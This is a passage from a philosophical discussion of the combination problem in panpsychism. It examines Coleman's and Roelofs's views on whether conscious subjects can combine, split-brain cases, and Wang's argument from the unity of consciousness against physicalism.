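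Coleman argues that this is impossible. Red's point of view consists in seeing only red. Ub sees both colours, perhaps as stripes or blended into purple, so it cannot also see only red and only blue. He adds that if Red disappeared but the redness in Ub's experience remained, Ub would notice no change, so Red's point of view was never part of Ub's.

The weakness in Coleman's first argument is the phrase "and nothing else". A map of France shows only France, but it can still be part of a map of Europe that also shows Germany. In the same way, Ub might have Red's experience of red without sharing Red's failure to see blue. His second argument is harder to answer in this way, but it assumes that the redness could remain in Ub's experience after Red had gone. If the experience of red belongs to both of them, that may not be possible.

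Panpsychists could instead say that small subjects cease to exist when they fuse into a large one. Coleman compares this to melting gold ingots into a single lump. We understand the lump's mass because masses add up, but points of view do not, so the new subject would be an unexplained extra, which these panpsychists wanted to avoid. Coleman recommends giving up the small subjects and keeping their qualities. Particles would then have something like redness or painfulness that nobody experiences until the particles form a brain. This view, which he calls neutral monism, avoids combining subjects, but its defenders have to make sense of a pain that nobody feels and explain how things that are not subjects could form a subject.

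### Roelofs's composite subjects

Roelofs (2015), in *Combining Minds*, defends the combination of subjects by separating three claims that its opponents tend to run together:

- **Simplicity.** A conscious subject cannot have parts.
- **Anti-nesting.** A conscious subject cannot have other conscious subjects as parts.
- **Anti-combination.** The experiences of a subject's parts, and the relations between them, cannot explain the subject's own experiences.

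Each claim implies the one below it, but not the one above it. Barnett defends the first, Putnam's rule about bees is close to the second, and Coleman's argument supports the third. Roelofs rejects all three, but claims only that composite subjects are possible, not that people are composite subjects.

People resist the idea that a whole could share the experiences of its parts because experience seems private, so that no two subjects could have the very same pain. Roelofs proposes a weaker kind of privacy that allows such sharing. Barnett might accept it in a secondary sense, as a house is on fire when its roof is. The house and the roof share one fire, and Roelofs likewise wants the whole and the part to share one pain.

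But sharing is not enough to answer James, because a group that shared the experiences of its twelve members would have twelve thoughts of single words, not one thought of a sentence. Roelofs therefore needs to explain unity too, and compares it to seeing a partly hidden object. When we see a dog behind a fence, the visible strips come with a sense of the rest of the dog. Similarly, each experience in a unified mind comes with a sense of the others. On this account, the twelve people lack a link between their experiences rather than a thinker without parts.

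The account makes composite subjects easier to understand and shows that James's example does not rule them out. It does not yet explain how an electron's experience could include a sense of anything else. Roelofs sees no sharp boundary in nature between matter arranged like a brain and matter arranged like a table leg. On this account, if consciousness is a basic feature of matter, every collection of particles therefore shares the experiences of its parts. Even tables and the solar system would then be conscious, though without thought, attention or memory. Strawson tried to avoid this result, and many people will see it as a reason to reject panpsychism.

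### The unity of experience and physicalism

Physicalists who think that atoms and single neurons feel nothing do not have to explain how small subjects combine, but they may have to explain how larger ones do. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain. In some experiments on these patients, each half seems to have its own experiences. If either half can be conscious alone, a physicalist has to say whether both halves of Anna's intact brain are conscious now and, if so, how their experiences relate to hers.

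Roelofs offers an answer that physicalists can use. A whole shares a part's experience to the extent that the experience is sensitive to what happens elsewhere in the whole, helps control it and works together with it. Cutting the connection reduces all three. Unity then comes in degrees, which fits the physical facts better than it fits the impression that Anna must be either one subject or two.

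Wang (2024), in *An Anti-physicalist Argument From the Unity of Consciousness*, argues that physicalism cannot account for unity. At any moment, Anna's experiences belong to one whole, and Wang holds that none of them could exist apart from such a whole. The parts of a physical thing, by contrast, can exist without it, as a chair's legs can exist without the chair and a neuron's particles without the neuron. Wang concludes that a unified experience is not made up of physical particles.

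Split-brain patients make it hard to be sure what an experience can exist without. But even if Wang is right about experiences, an experience might be an activity of atoms, as a whirlpool is an activity of water molecules. Each molecule could exist without the whirlpool, but the left side of the whirlpool could not keep turning without the right side. Wang considers a similar reply from functionalists and answers that a functional whole is more than an aggregate of particles. That is true if an aggregate is just a heap, but an arrangement of particles is also more than a heap. So the argument counts against identifying Anna's mind with a heap of atoms, but it leaves open that her mind is what an arrangement of atoms does.

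### A new problem or the old one?

Barnett's argument mostly restates the hard problem. The night-sky view of a body is disturbing because of the explanatory gap. In a 2008 paper, Barnett suggests instead that our reactions to zombies, the explanatory gap and Block's examples come from a hidden belief that conscious beings are simple, meaning that they have no parts. But the gap remains when we think about something simple. Even if an electron has no parts, its mass, charge and spin give us no idea why it should feel anything.

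Panpsychists face an additional problem, the combination problem, which is to explain how multiple conscious subjects could combine into one. Someone who says that atoms are not conscious avoids this problem but still faces the hard problem.

Cutter also regards the problem of the many as largely separate from the zombie and Mary arguments. It applies more broadly, even to physicalists who follow Russell in saying that matter has a hidden nature that accounts for consciousness. He is right that the arguments have different premises, but the problem of the many would be less troubling if someone solved the hard problem. The number of clouds doesn't trouble us because, once we know where all the droplets are, no further fact about the sky depends on how we count. If we understood how atoms produce a pain, we might see that counting the subjects who have it is similar. At present we can't tell,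 so it still seems that there must be a definite number of subjects in Anna's chair.
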